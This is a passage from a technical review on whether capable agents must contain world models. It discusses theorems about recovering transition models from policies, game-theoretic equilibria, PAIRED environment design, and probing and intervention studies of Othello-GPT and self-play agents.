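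Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals suffice. He has the agent choose between r successes in a row and s failures in a row. For the sticky door, ten openings in a row have probability 0.3¹⁰, slightly less than the probability of 33 failures in a row and slightly more than that of 34. An optimal robot therefore chooses the failures when s is 33 and the openings when s is 34, which shows that the probability of opening lies between 0.299 and 0.303.

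However, each of those results has a probability of only about six in a million. A robot that learned by trial and error would almost never achieve either, so it could hardly learn from training which to prefer. A theorem can assume near-optimal choices between such unlikely results, but training has to produce those choices, and it would probably do so only by giving the robot general knowledge about the door.

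The result is harder to interpret when part of the world is hidden. Cifuentes proves that it still holds, even if every state looks the same to the agent. The proof works because his goals refer to the true states. For these goals, the best strategy after the first action is to move at random, and the agent will eventually reach the door and push it often enough without knowing where it is. The agent only has to decide which condition to bet on, which requires knowing the probability. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent for which everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. Cifuentes acknowledges that a penalty for taking a long time might also invalidate the result, since random movement would no longer be best.

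Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on every goal with a limit on average regret, which is a more realistic assumption about trained systems. He treats each test as a bet on whether an event will happen. If m is the distance between the event's probability and one half, and w is the probability that the agent makes the worse bet, then

regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

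For an event with probability 0.8, m is 0.3, and an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret of 0.75. To keep regret on such bets to 0.05, an agent can bet wrongly at most about 7% of the time. For an event with probability 0.51, an agent that always bets wrongly has a regret of only 0.04. An agent with low regret must therefore know which outcome is more likely when the probability is far from 0.5, but not when it is close to 0.5.

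The weaker assumption leads to a weaker guarantee about the recovered model's accuracy. In the fully visible case, Nayebi's upper bound on the model's average error never falls below the average regret, however long the goals are, whereas Richens and colleagues' bound shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer.

### What an agent must remember

Nayebi's theorem about memory is more relevant to card games and other settings with hidden information. He considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation but have opposite best bets. Suppose an event has probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it must bet the same way, and its regret across the pair averages 0.375 whatever it does. If such pairs are common in the agent's tests, it can achieve low regret only if its memory distinguishes the two histories.

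This is still less than a full belief state. An agent that bets correctly on an event with probability 0.6 makes the same bet when the probability is 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which every optimal bet is the same although some of the probabilities differ, so no one can tell from the bets which environment the agent is in. To recover the probabilities, he needs a richer set of tests, in which the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known chances of winning. An agent that prefers the event to a 70% lottery, and an 80% lottery to the event, puts the event's probability between 0.7 and 0.8.

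In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for an agent that has to work in several environments without being told which one it is in, whereas Richens and Everitt's agent knows how its conditions have changed. Suppose two mazes contain identical-looking junctions, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. If every nearly optimal route passes through the junction, the agent's memory there must usually differ between the mazes.

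They also calculate how different the memories must be. Suppose the agent falls short of the best possible value by 0.1, and a wrong turn would lose 1 unit of value, or 0.8 after adjusting for delay and the chance of reaching the junction. The total variation distance between the agent's memory states in the two mazes must then be at least 1 − 0.1/0.8 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.75, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

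A single remembered bit, "left maze" or "right maze", would satisfy this condition. The agent could react in a fixed way to each value of this state representation and would not need a transition model.

Yamin and colleagues derive a world model in a second theorem, but under a much stronger assumption. They assume that the agent's memory is sufficient to estimate the value of each action for an additional set of goals, which they choose so that each value equals a prediction about the next state. The transition probabilities can then be computed from the memory. Because the assumption already puts most of this information in the memory, the first theorem is better evidence that competence alone constrains the agent.

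### Containing a model without using one

All of these results concern the information a policy contains. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A lookup table, for example, can encode a world model without doing any planning.

An agent could perform perfectly on the proof's goals by looking up actions in two tables, without ever predicting anything. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts, there are 50 values of k for each combination, so a table of 100,000 entries could list the correct first action for every either-or goal in the proof. A second table of 400 entries could list which action to take in each state to reach each other state. The recovery method would still extract an accurate transition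 model from this agent.

The theorem guarantees that filling in the tables required information about the transitions, whether a person or a training process did it. It doesn't restrict the form in which the agent keeps that information.

It is plausible that real agents couldn't store such tables and would use a transition model instead, but this is an argument about efficiency that none of the theorems proves. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals up to depth n is roughly 2 raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with n. An agent of limited size that handles all of them would have to compress its answers, and a transition model is an efficient way to do that. Schulz makes much the same argument about animals. However, the proofs use only a small subset of the goals, and competence on that subset is also compatible with a table.

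In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reconsider what a model is because of the gap between information and mechanism. They prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new input arrives. On their account, the model depends on the observer's interpretation and isn't simply a property of the agent. The beliefs may also be trivial. An observer could interpret the closed shutter as believing only that the weather is in some state or other, a belief that would never need updating.

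Richens and colleagues partly answer this. They note that observers can fit beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random, so finding a fit doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. Their own method recovers the true transition probabilities to within a known error, which would be impossible from a random agent's behaviour. An agent that meets their conditions therefore carries information about its world. Analysing its choices alone can't show whether it uses that information when it acts, because that depends on its internal workings.

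The theorems also show only that an agent must make the distinctions its tests require. Nayebi states explicitly that no such theorem can compel an agent to distinguish situations if none of its goals depends on the difference. In chess, two positions might differ only in the square of a distant bishop. If the best moves are the same in both, now and in the play that usually follows, a program can treat them as one position and still win every game it is likely to play. It comes under pressure to separate them only if the bishop matters in its games often enough for the mistake to affect its results.

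## What an opponent adds in theory

The proof by Richens and colleagues needs only either-or choices by an agent alone in its environment. They conclude that an animal would need a world model if it had to get such choices right without repeated attempts, perhaps because a mistake would kill it. They suggest that special pressures, such as uncertain resources or a complex social life, may therefore not be needed to explain how advanced cognition evolved.

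An opponent could still matter if competition is a good way to acquire the competence the theorems assume. But competition can also favour strategies that require no internal model.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent does so with probability q, the matcher's average gain per round is

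(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

A matcher who chooses at random has p = 0.5, so the average gain is 0 whatever the opponent does. This strategy needs no memory and no model of the opponent. As *Decision-Making in Repeated Games* recounts, John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games in 1928. The theorem implies that in any such game with finitely many options, each player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees the best average result that player can be sure of against any opponent.

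If the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, a matcher who always shows heads gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 a round on average. A running count is enough memory to notice the bias. After ten rounds, there is about an 85% chance that the opponent has shown more heads than tails.

However, a matcher who always shows heads loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to tails. Showing heads 60% of the time gains only 0.08 a round against the biased opponent but can lose at most 0.2. Any strategy that profits from the opponent's bias is itself biased, so another player could exploit it.

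Exploiting an opponent can also require little knowledge of its strategy. In matching pennies, always showing heads is the matcher's best reply whether the opponent shows heads 51% or 99% of the time, so the matcher only needs to know which side is more common.

### Equilibrium play without memory

Two players can choose their actions at random, with probabilities set so that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Such a pair of strategies is an equilibrium. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) extended this idea to games that move between states. Both players observe the current state and act at the same time. Their actions determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Each round also has some chance of being the last, which has the same effect as discounting future payoffs.

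According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, both players in a zero-sum game of this kind have optimal strategies that are stationary, meaning they depend only on the current state. A player therefore does not need to remember how the opponent has behaved so far.

To find these strategies, we can treat each state as a small game whose payoffs include the value of whatever state comes next:

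v(s) = val[r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′)]

Here a and b are the two players' actions, r is the first player's immediate payoff, γ is the discount factor and P gives the transition probabilities. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and "val" means the average payoff the first player can guarantee in the small game.

The calculation uses the transition probabilities, but it may not be possible to recover them from the resulting strategy. Suppose matching on heads leads to a state worth 2 to the matcher after discounting, matching on tails leads to one worth 1, and a mismatch leads to one worth 0. The matcher should show heads a third of the time, which gains 2/3 on average whatever the opponent does. If matching on heads led instead to a state worth 4 half the time and one worth 0 otherwise, the matcher should still show heads a third of the time, so nobody could tell from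 this strategy which transition probabilities are correct.

In principle, a purely reactive policy can play a fully visible game perfectly by using a table with one entry for each state. Chess has far too many positions for such a table, but so does a large puzzle without an opponent.

*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* notes that Fink extended the existence result to games with more players and payoffs that aren't zero-sum. In those games, an equilibrium strategy may do badly if the other players don't follow theirs, so a player has more reason to model the others.

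### Hidden cards and belief states

Players in Shapley's games see the whole state, but poker players can't see one another's cards. Suppose a player holds a king and the opponent is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen. The pot contains 2 chips, and the opponent bets 1 more. If the player calls, the higher card wins, so the player gains 3 chips against a queen and loses 1 against an ace. Calling is worthwhile if the probability of a queen is above 1/4.

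That probability depends on how often the opponent bluffs. If the opponent always bets with an ace and bets with a fraction f of queens, Bayes' rule gives

P(queen | bet) = f / (1 + f)

The player should fold against an opponent who never bluffs but call against one who always bets, since the probability is then 1/2. The player therefore needs to model the opponent's betting as well as the deck to form an accurate belief about the hidden card.

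However, the player can reach equilibrium without calculating this belief. If there is no further betting, at equilibrium the opponent bluffs with a third of queens, which makes the probability exactly 1/4, and the player calls two-thirds of the time. The player can memorise that calling fraction without knowing where it came from.

Longer games require memory too. Suppose two hands have the same visible cards and pot, but the opponent made the earlier raise in one and the player made it in the other. If the probability of a queen is 0.1 in the first hand and 0.4 in the second, the player should fold in the first and call in the second. Nayebi's argument about memory implies that a player who often faces such pairs must remember something that distinguishes them to do well.

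A full belief state would be enough for this. But Yamin and colleagues point out that the standard theory shows only that belief states are sufficient for optimal decisions, not that agents must have them. In the example, the player only has to remember who raised. With more betting rounds, bet sizes and possible hands, the player has to distinguish many more histories, and a probability distribution over the opponent's cards becomes an efficient way to summarize them. Hidden information therefore makes it more useful for a game-playing network to develop something like a belief state than it would be in a fully visible game.

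### How games depart from the theorems' assumptions

Self-play usually trains an agent only to win, while the theorem by Richens and colleagues requires an agent trained for many goals. A chess program may trap a knight or advance a pawn, but only when this helps it win, so its choices reveal only the information that matters for winning.

An opponent with a fixed strategy satisfies the theorem's condition that transition probabilities stay fixed, because we can treat the opponent as part of the environment. If σ(b | s) is the probability that the opponent takes action b in state s, the agent faces the transition probabilities

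P(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum runs over the opponent's actions. The theorem could then recover a model of the game and the opponent combined, provided its other assumptions held. If the opponent learns, σ changes and the combined model becomes inaccurate. For example, a defender who used to block a corridor 30% of the time may start to block it 80% of the time. The rules of the game, P(s′ | s, a, b), stay the same. An agent that represented them separately would only have to update its model of the defender, but the theorem doesn't require this separation.

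Cifuentes lets the agent choose at random, as matching pennies requires, but his extension still assumes fixed transition probabilities. A good enough defender could also keep the agent out of part of the environment permanently, which would violate the condition that every state can be reached from every other.

Equilibrium play also removes the reward for distinguishing between opponents. Yamin and colleagues' theorem about memory can apply to games if we treat each opponent as a different hidden environment. Suppose a matcher faces one opponent who shows heads 70% of the time and another who shows tails 70% of the time. To gain nearly 0.4 a round from both, the matcher must remember something that distinguishes them. A matcher who always chooses heads or tails with equal probability can't lose on average to either and needs no such memory. The theorem doesn't apply to this matcher because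 it falls 0.4 a round short of the best possible result against each opponent.

Self-play trains an agent to do well against copies of itself. Early in training, those copies have biases that the agent can exploit if it detects them. If training reaches an equilibrium, the agent can no longer gain by adapting to the copies.

### Varied opponents as changed conditions

Richens and Everitt's theorem suits games better in one respect, because it keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. A new opponent changes how the environment responds to the agent, so training against varied opponents resembles training under varied conditions. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions for any other goal that depends on the same variables. An agent that can win under enough different conditions would therefore have the information needed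 for many other goals, which could make up for having trained on only one.

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, but they expected that it could be extended. Yamin and colleagues report that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows what has changed, whereas a player may know nothing about a new opponent. This is less of a problem, because an agent that copes without this information could also cope when given it, by ignoring it.

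A more serious limitation is that opponents vary only their own moves, while the full result requires good decisions after interventions on all of the environment's variables. No chess opponent changes how a bishop moves, so an agent could beat all of them without any information about what would happen if bishops moved differently. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have less complete causal knowledge.

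### PAIRED

An adversary can also vary the environment itself, but if it is trained only to make the learner fail, it may create impossible tasks. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED to prevent this. The designers specify which features of the environment can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and the adversary chooses their values. Two agents then attempt each environment. One is the learner, called the protagonist, and the other is an antagonist on the adversary's side. The adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret:

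regret ≈ antagonist's score − protagonist's score

Some invented scores illustrate the effect:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An adversary trained only to minimise the protagonist's score would wall off the goal. PAIRED's adversary gets no reward for that, so it builds a winding corridor instead. If quicker solutions score higher, its reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

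Dennis and colleagues prove that, at the equilibrium of this game, the protagonist's policy minimizes its largest regret across all the environments the adversary can create. The proof assumes that the adversary and antagonist together make the best possible response to the protagonist. If that largest regret is small, the protagonist meets the kind of condition that Richens and Everitt assume, a limit on regret across a range of environments.

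In the PAIRED maze experiments, the agents had networks with memory and could see only the area near them. In a hand-designed labyrinth that they had not trained on, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials. Agents trained against an adversary that only minimised their score succeeded in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never did. In another difficult maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. Training against an adversary was therefore not enough by itself for good performance. These success rates don't measure whether the PAIRED agents had a world model.

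The theoretical guarantee may not hold in practice. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that agents learning together may never reach an equilibrium. The estimate of regret can also be wrong. If both agents fail in a solvable maze, the estimate is zero even though the protagonist's true regret is high.

Even accurate regret estimates can lead to unhelpful training. Suppose the goal is behind one of two identical doors, and opening the wrong one ends the attempt. The protagonist can only guess, so its regret can't fall below 0.5 in the worst case. The adversary may keep producing such mazes even though other mazes would teach the protagonist more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman et al., 2024) identified this problem.

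Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, found that the adversary didn't have to learn to build environments. They generated mazes at random and trained agents on those with high estimated regret. These agents did better in unfamiliar mazes than PAIRED agents did. Random generation supplied the variety, and selection still favoured mazes where the agents had room to improve.

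All of these methods are limited to the environments their generators can produce. The maze generator in PAIRED chooses only the starting point, the goal and the walls. It can't make the floor slippery, so an agent could have no information about how to move on a slippery floor and still have zero regret in every maze the generator produces.

Dennis and colleagues did find some robustness to changes that the adversary couldn't make. In a second experiment, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. PAIRED agents coped better with changes in mass and friction than agents trained against a score-minimising adversary, though neither adversary could change those properties. The equilibrium result doesn't predict this, since it covers only changes the adversary can make.

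## How internal world models are detected

An agent could do well in unfamiliar mazes by building a map of each one, or by relying on habits that work in most mazes, such as following the left-hand wall. Researchers have several methods for finding out which it does, but each can mislead. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied three of them to a small network, Othello-GPT, and later researchers have used the same or similar networks to test the methods themselves.

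In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of the squares played so far does not directly give the position.

Othello-GPT receives only the list of moves played so far, without the rules or the layout of the board, and returns a probability for each possible next move. It was trained only to predict the next move in recorded games, with no opponent and no reward for winning, so it is not a product of adversarial training. It is a good test case for detection methods because its input doesn't show the board.

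Li and colleagues trained one version of their network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games, in which human experts were presumably trying to win. The championship version trained on four-fifths of about 140,000 games, so the random-game version had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from.

### Behavioural tests

The simplest test is whether the network's top choice is a legal move. In games outside the training set, the random-game network chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, the championship network 5.17% and an untrained network 93.29%. To check for memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a new network on random games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. It still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating games from its training.

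Legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game makes a legal choice in more than 99% of states.

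A program that chose squares at random would do much worse at Othello, where most squares are illegal on most turns. But a test of the next move can detect only differences that affect that move, and two positions may allow the same moves now but different ones five turns later.

### Probes and their baselines

A probe looks for the board in the network's internal activity. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of the activity, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small neural network. These are the lowest error rates they found in any layer:

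| Network | Games in training | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship | about 112,000 | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20 million | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. Probes on the untrained network do much better, because even random weights preserve some information about which squares have been played. An accuracy of 75% would therefore be no evidence that training had produced a representation of the board.

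The championship network had far less data than the network trained on random games, so the table doesn't establish that games played to win teach a network less about the board. The difference could come from the amount of data, the style of play, or both.

A powerful probe might also compute the board position from traces of the moves instead of reading it from the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a safeguard in 2019 called a control task. Researchers train the probe on arbitrary labels, and if it learns them about as well as the real ones, its accuracy reflects its own capacity. A simpler control is to shuffle the correct answers so they no longer match the inputs. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) used shuffled answers to check probes of agents that control simulated machines. In most conditions, the probes' errors for positions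 were at most 7% of the errors with shuffled answers. For velocities they were as high as 22%, so the agents' internal activity encoded velocity less accurately.

Probes can also miss a representation. Li and colleagues concluded from the poor results of their linear probes that the network didn't encode the board in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it did, with pieces encoded as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Their linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with 75% for black, white and empty.

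A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. If 1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

colour = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from them, though it can recover m directly. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour instead of m.

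A probe's success can be ambiguous too. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that when probes can read several descriptions of the world from the same activity, they can't show which one the network uses. Success may also be weak evidence of what the network has computed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello network, so much of the board may be fairly easy to derive from the list of moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a learned world model therefore also requires running the same probe on the raw moves.

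### Sparse feature dictionaries

A probe can find only what a researcher trains it to look for. A sparse dictionary starts without labels. Researchers train a second network to rebuild each pattern of activity x from a large stock of directions dᵢ:

x ≈ Σ wᵢdᵢ

The training penalises using many directions at once, so most of the weights wᵢ are zero for any given input. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate each direction and try to work out what it represents.

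*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied dictionary learning to a smaller Othello network. Some of the directions it found responded to a move on a particular square, and others to the current contents of a square. The paper reports that the dictionary recovered every type of feature that earlier researchers had found with probes, which makes it less likely that the board representation was an artifact of the probes. But people still have to interpret the directions, and a direction that matches a fact about the board may have no effect on the network's moves.

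### Changing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board by editing that representation. They adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the network finish its calculation. If N moves were legal on the altered board, they compared the network's top N choices with those moves and counted each missing legal move and each illegal choice as an error.

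The change to the network reduced the average number of errors in its choices, measured against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised responses to those boards from its training games.

Nanda and colleagues achieved similar results by adding a single direction, such as "mine", to the activity in each layer. They also found that the network encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and that removing this information for a disc changed the network's choices. This information covers only a move already made, whereas a transition model would also cover moves not yet made. Researchers have looked for information about future moves in other networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues,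 reports representations of future moves that are crucial to a chess network's output in some positions.

Li and colleagues also used interventions to measure how much each square affected the network's top predicted move. In the random-game network, the squares that mattered were mostly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it was predicting moves that experts choose for strategic reasons. So although the championship network's internal board was less accurate, the network seems to have used more of it to predict each move. Li and colleagues illustrated this with maps of individual positions but did not measure it across many games.

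Activation patching is a related method. Researchers record activity in one part of the network while it processes one input, then copy that activity into the same part while the network processes another. If the output changes accordingly, that part carries information the output depends on. He and colleagues note that the mixed activity may be unlike anything the network normally produces, so the behaviour may be unrepresentative. They add that other parts of the network may compensate for the change, which can hide the importance of the part under test. Li and colleagues had a similar problem when they edited the board, and had to repeat the edit in several layers because later layers partly restored the original disc.

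Even a successful edit doesn't show that the network always relies on its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them may be legal, so a simpler rule could be enough. Editing the board late in the game still changed the network's choices correctly, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

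### The circularity objection

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the edits as proof that the represented board causally determines the network's moves. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report a similar standard from recent philosophical work, by which an internal feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and the system exploits it in a way that explains its success.

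Richens and colleagues object that this use of interventions risks circular reasoning. Researchers conclude that some activity represents the world because the agent's behaviour stays appropriate when they change that activity. But behaving appropriately under such changes is close to the ability from which Richens and Everitt derive a causal world model. On this view, researchers who require such behaviour have already assumed that the agent has the model they want to demonstrate.

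The objection is strongest against general claims about which agents have world models, because the test may pick out only agents that already behave as if they had one. It is weaker against the Othello-GPT result. Li and colleagues trained their probe on board positions, not on the effects of edits, so editing a disc could easily have failed to produce the legal moves of the altered board.

Richens and colleagues also warn that when researchers supply the labels, the world model may be in the agent, in the probe or in the two jointly. Their own method of querying an agent's policy avoids this problem, but they acknowledge that it may miss knowledge that probes might find in an agent that plans badly.

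### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't work out the board as a person would, by updating the position after each of up to 60 moves. In 2024, researchers who traced the network's individual neurons argued that it instead combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board.

One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. It doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes responds when the update is wrong, but later layers then correct the record. Other neurons respond to arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. In three of the layers, single neurons identified about three-quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that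 the network also contains a single compact method.

Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, an accurate board representation is a world model even if many local rules produce it. The edits also show that the network uses this representation. But local rules give less reason to expect success in unusual positions, because each rule covers only patterns that were common enough in training for the network to learn. Beckmann and Queloz argue that sophisticated mechanisms and simple heuristics coexist in the same network, so researchers should identify which handles a given task.

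### Equivalent histories

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello position, so a network that keeps track of the position should allow the same continuations whichever sequence led to it. Vafa and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper by taking two openings that led to the same board and having the network generate 30 continuations of one. The network failed if it gave any move in those continuations a probability of 1% or less after the other opening.

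Another test compares openings that lead to different boards. The network should accept some continuations after one opening and reject them after the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that it makes.

| Othello network | Same board treated alike | Precision for different boards | Recall for different boards |
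|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The championship network's score of zero may be partly due to the scoring method. The network predicts what experts would play, so it could give a legal but poor move a probability slightly above 1% after one opening and slightly below 1% after the other. The test would count that as a failure even if the network represented the board correctly.

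In a second experiment, which is harder to explain away, Vafa and colleagues let each network play whole games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 1% of moves, the championship network completed only 66% of games legally. If games last 60 moves, about 45% would contain at least one replacement, so roughly three-quarters of the games with a replacement must have included an illegal move. When they replaced 10% of moves, the championship network completed 5% of games legally and the random-game network completed 97%.

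They found a similar pattern in networks that predict taxi directions in Manhattan. All three networks in the table almost always chose a legal next turn, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activity:

| Training routes | Number of routes | Probe accuracy | Same state treated alike | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
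| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 31 million | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A probe can evidently be right more than 90% of the time even when the network has no coherent map. The table also bears on the unequal Othello training sets. The network trained on simulated traffic was larger than the shortest-route network and was trained on about ten times as many routes, but it did no better on detours. More data of the same narrow kind didn't help, so variety probably explains much of the random-walk network's advantage. None of this training involved an opponent.

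### What a network extrapolates to

In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether networks reuse what they have learned. They trained a network further on a few examples of a new task whose answers depend only on the state of the world. If the network has a model of that state, it should extrapolate from the examples in a way that is consistent with that model.

One network, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, learned to predict planetary positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which depends only on the masses of the planet and sun and the distance between them. They fitted formulas to its predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. A comparison model given the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

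In one test using Othello, researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled games. If a network relies on the board, it should give the same label to games that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to games that lead to different boards. A transformer, the type of network used for Othello-GPT, that had first learned to predict moves scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for separating different boards, where 1 is perfect. Without that earlier training, it scored 0.708 and 0.843.

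The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained one to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This fits Nayebi's point that an agent only needs to make the distinctions its tests require.

The 2024 tests measured how consistently a network used the board for the task it was trained on, while the 2025 test measured whether it used the board for a new task. A network could therefore fail the 2025 test despite nearly perfect scores on the 2024 tests, like those of the random-game network. Weaker training may also explain part of the failure, since the Othello networks' top choices in the 2025 study were legal about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the random-game network. Even so, Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better scores on the random labels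 also did better on new tasks, such as judging which colour had more discs.

### Testing predictions of what happens next

A network can represent the current state accurately and still predict future states badly, so a probe for the current state can't detect a faulty transition model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrated this with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They added random errors to the predictions of a perfect transition model. Probes could still read the current state perfectly, but the controller performed worse.

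The same researchers also tested three kinds of agent that learn an explicit transition model. They had each model predict its own internal state many steps ahead for a known series of actions, then compared the prediction with the internal state it formed from what actually happened. Two of the three, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even when these predictions became inaccurate within a few steps. Good performance is thus weak evidence of an accurate transition model, even in agents designed to have one. The test requires a separate component that predicts the next state, which most networks trained by self-play lack.

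### A checklist

A claim that a system has a world model should specify whether it means a state representation or a transition model. The following evidence would support it:

- The model is present if a probe or sparse dictionary recovers it on new inputs, and does so much better than the same method applied to an untrained network, arbitrary labels or the raw input. A failed probe counts against it only if researchers have tried several descriptions of the world.
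- The model is used if changing the represented fact changes behaviour as a real change in that fact would require. The evidence is stronger if this also works in situations that the training could not have included.
- The model is general if the system treats different histories of the same state alike, copes when forced off its usual path, and draws on the same state when it learns a new task. A transition model should also predict accurately several steps ahead, for actions the system would not normally choose.

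## What has been found inside networks trained by self-play

Othello-GPT was trained without an opponent, but researchers have used similar methods to study agents trained against opponents in two team video games and in the board games Go, Hex and chess. The video-game agents learned without a search program, but researchers decoded information from them without testing whether the agents use it. Researchers intervened on the chess network, but that network learned from the results of a search.

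### Capture the flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. A tagged player drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to base. An agent sees only the view in front of it, so most of the map and the other players are usually hidden. Thirty agents trained together on randomly generated maps through a population-based form of self-play, in which each played with and against others of similar skill.

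To find out what information the agents held, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?". They applied each question to five moments, from shortly before the present to shortly after it, and trained a linear probe for each of the 200 resulting facts. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a situation where the fact is true above one where it is false, so guessing scores 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on the main agent and 70% on a simpler agent trained only with copies of itself.

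That difference does not measure the effect of having an opponent, since both agents had opponents. The main agent also had a more elaborate memory and a reward scheme that evolved during training, so its more varied opponents are only one possible reason for the higher score.

Some facts could be read from a single unit of the network. For example, one unit was active only when the agent's teammate was carrying the flag. After 45,000 games, many units jointly encoded this information, and by about 200,000 games one unit encoded it alone. Whether a teammate has the flag matters to several decisions, such as whether to escort the teammate or defend the base, so this unit could serve as a decoupled representation in Sterelny's sense. Jaderberg and colleagues did not run an intervention to test this.

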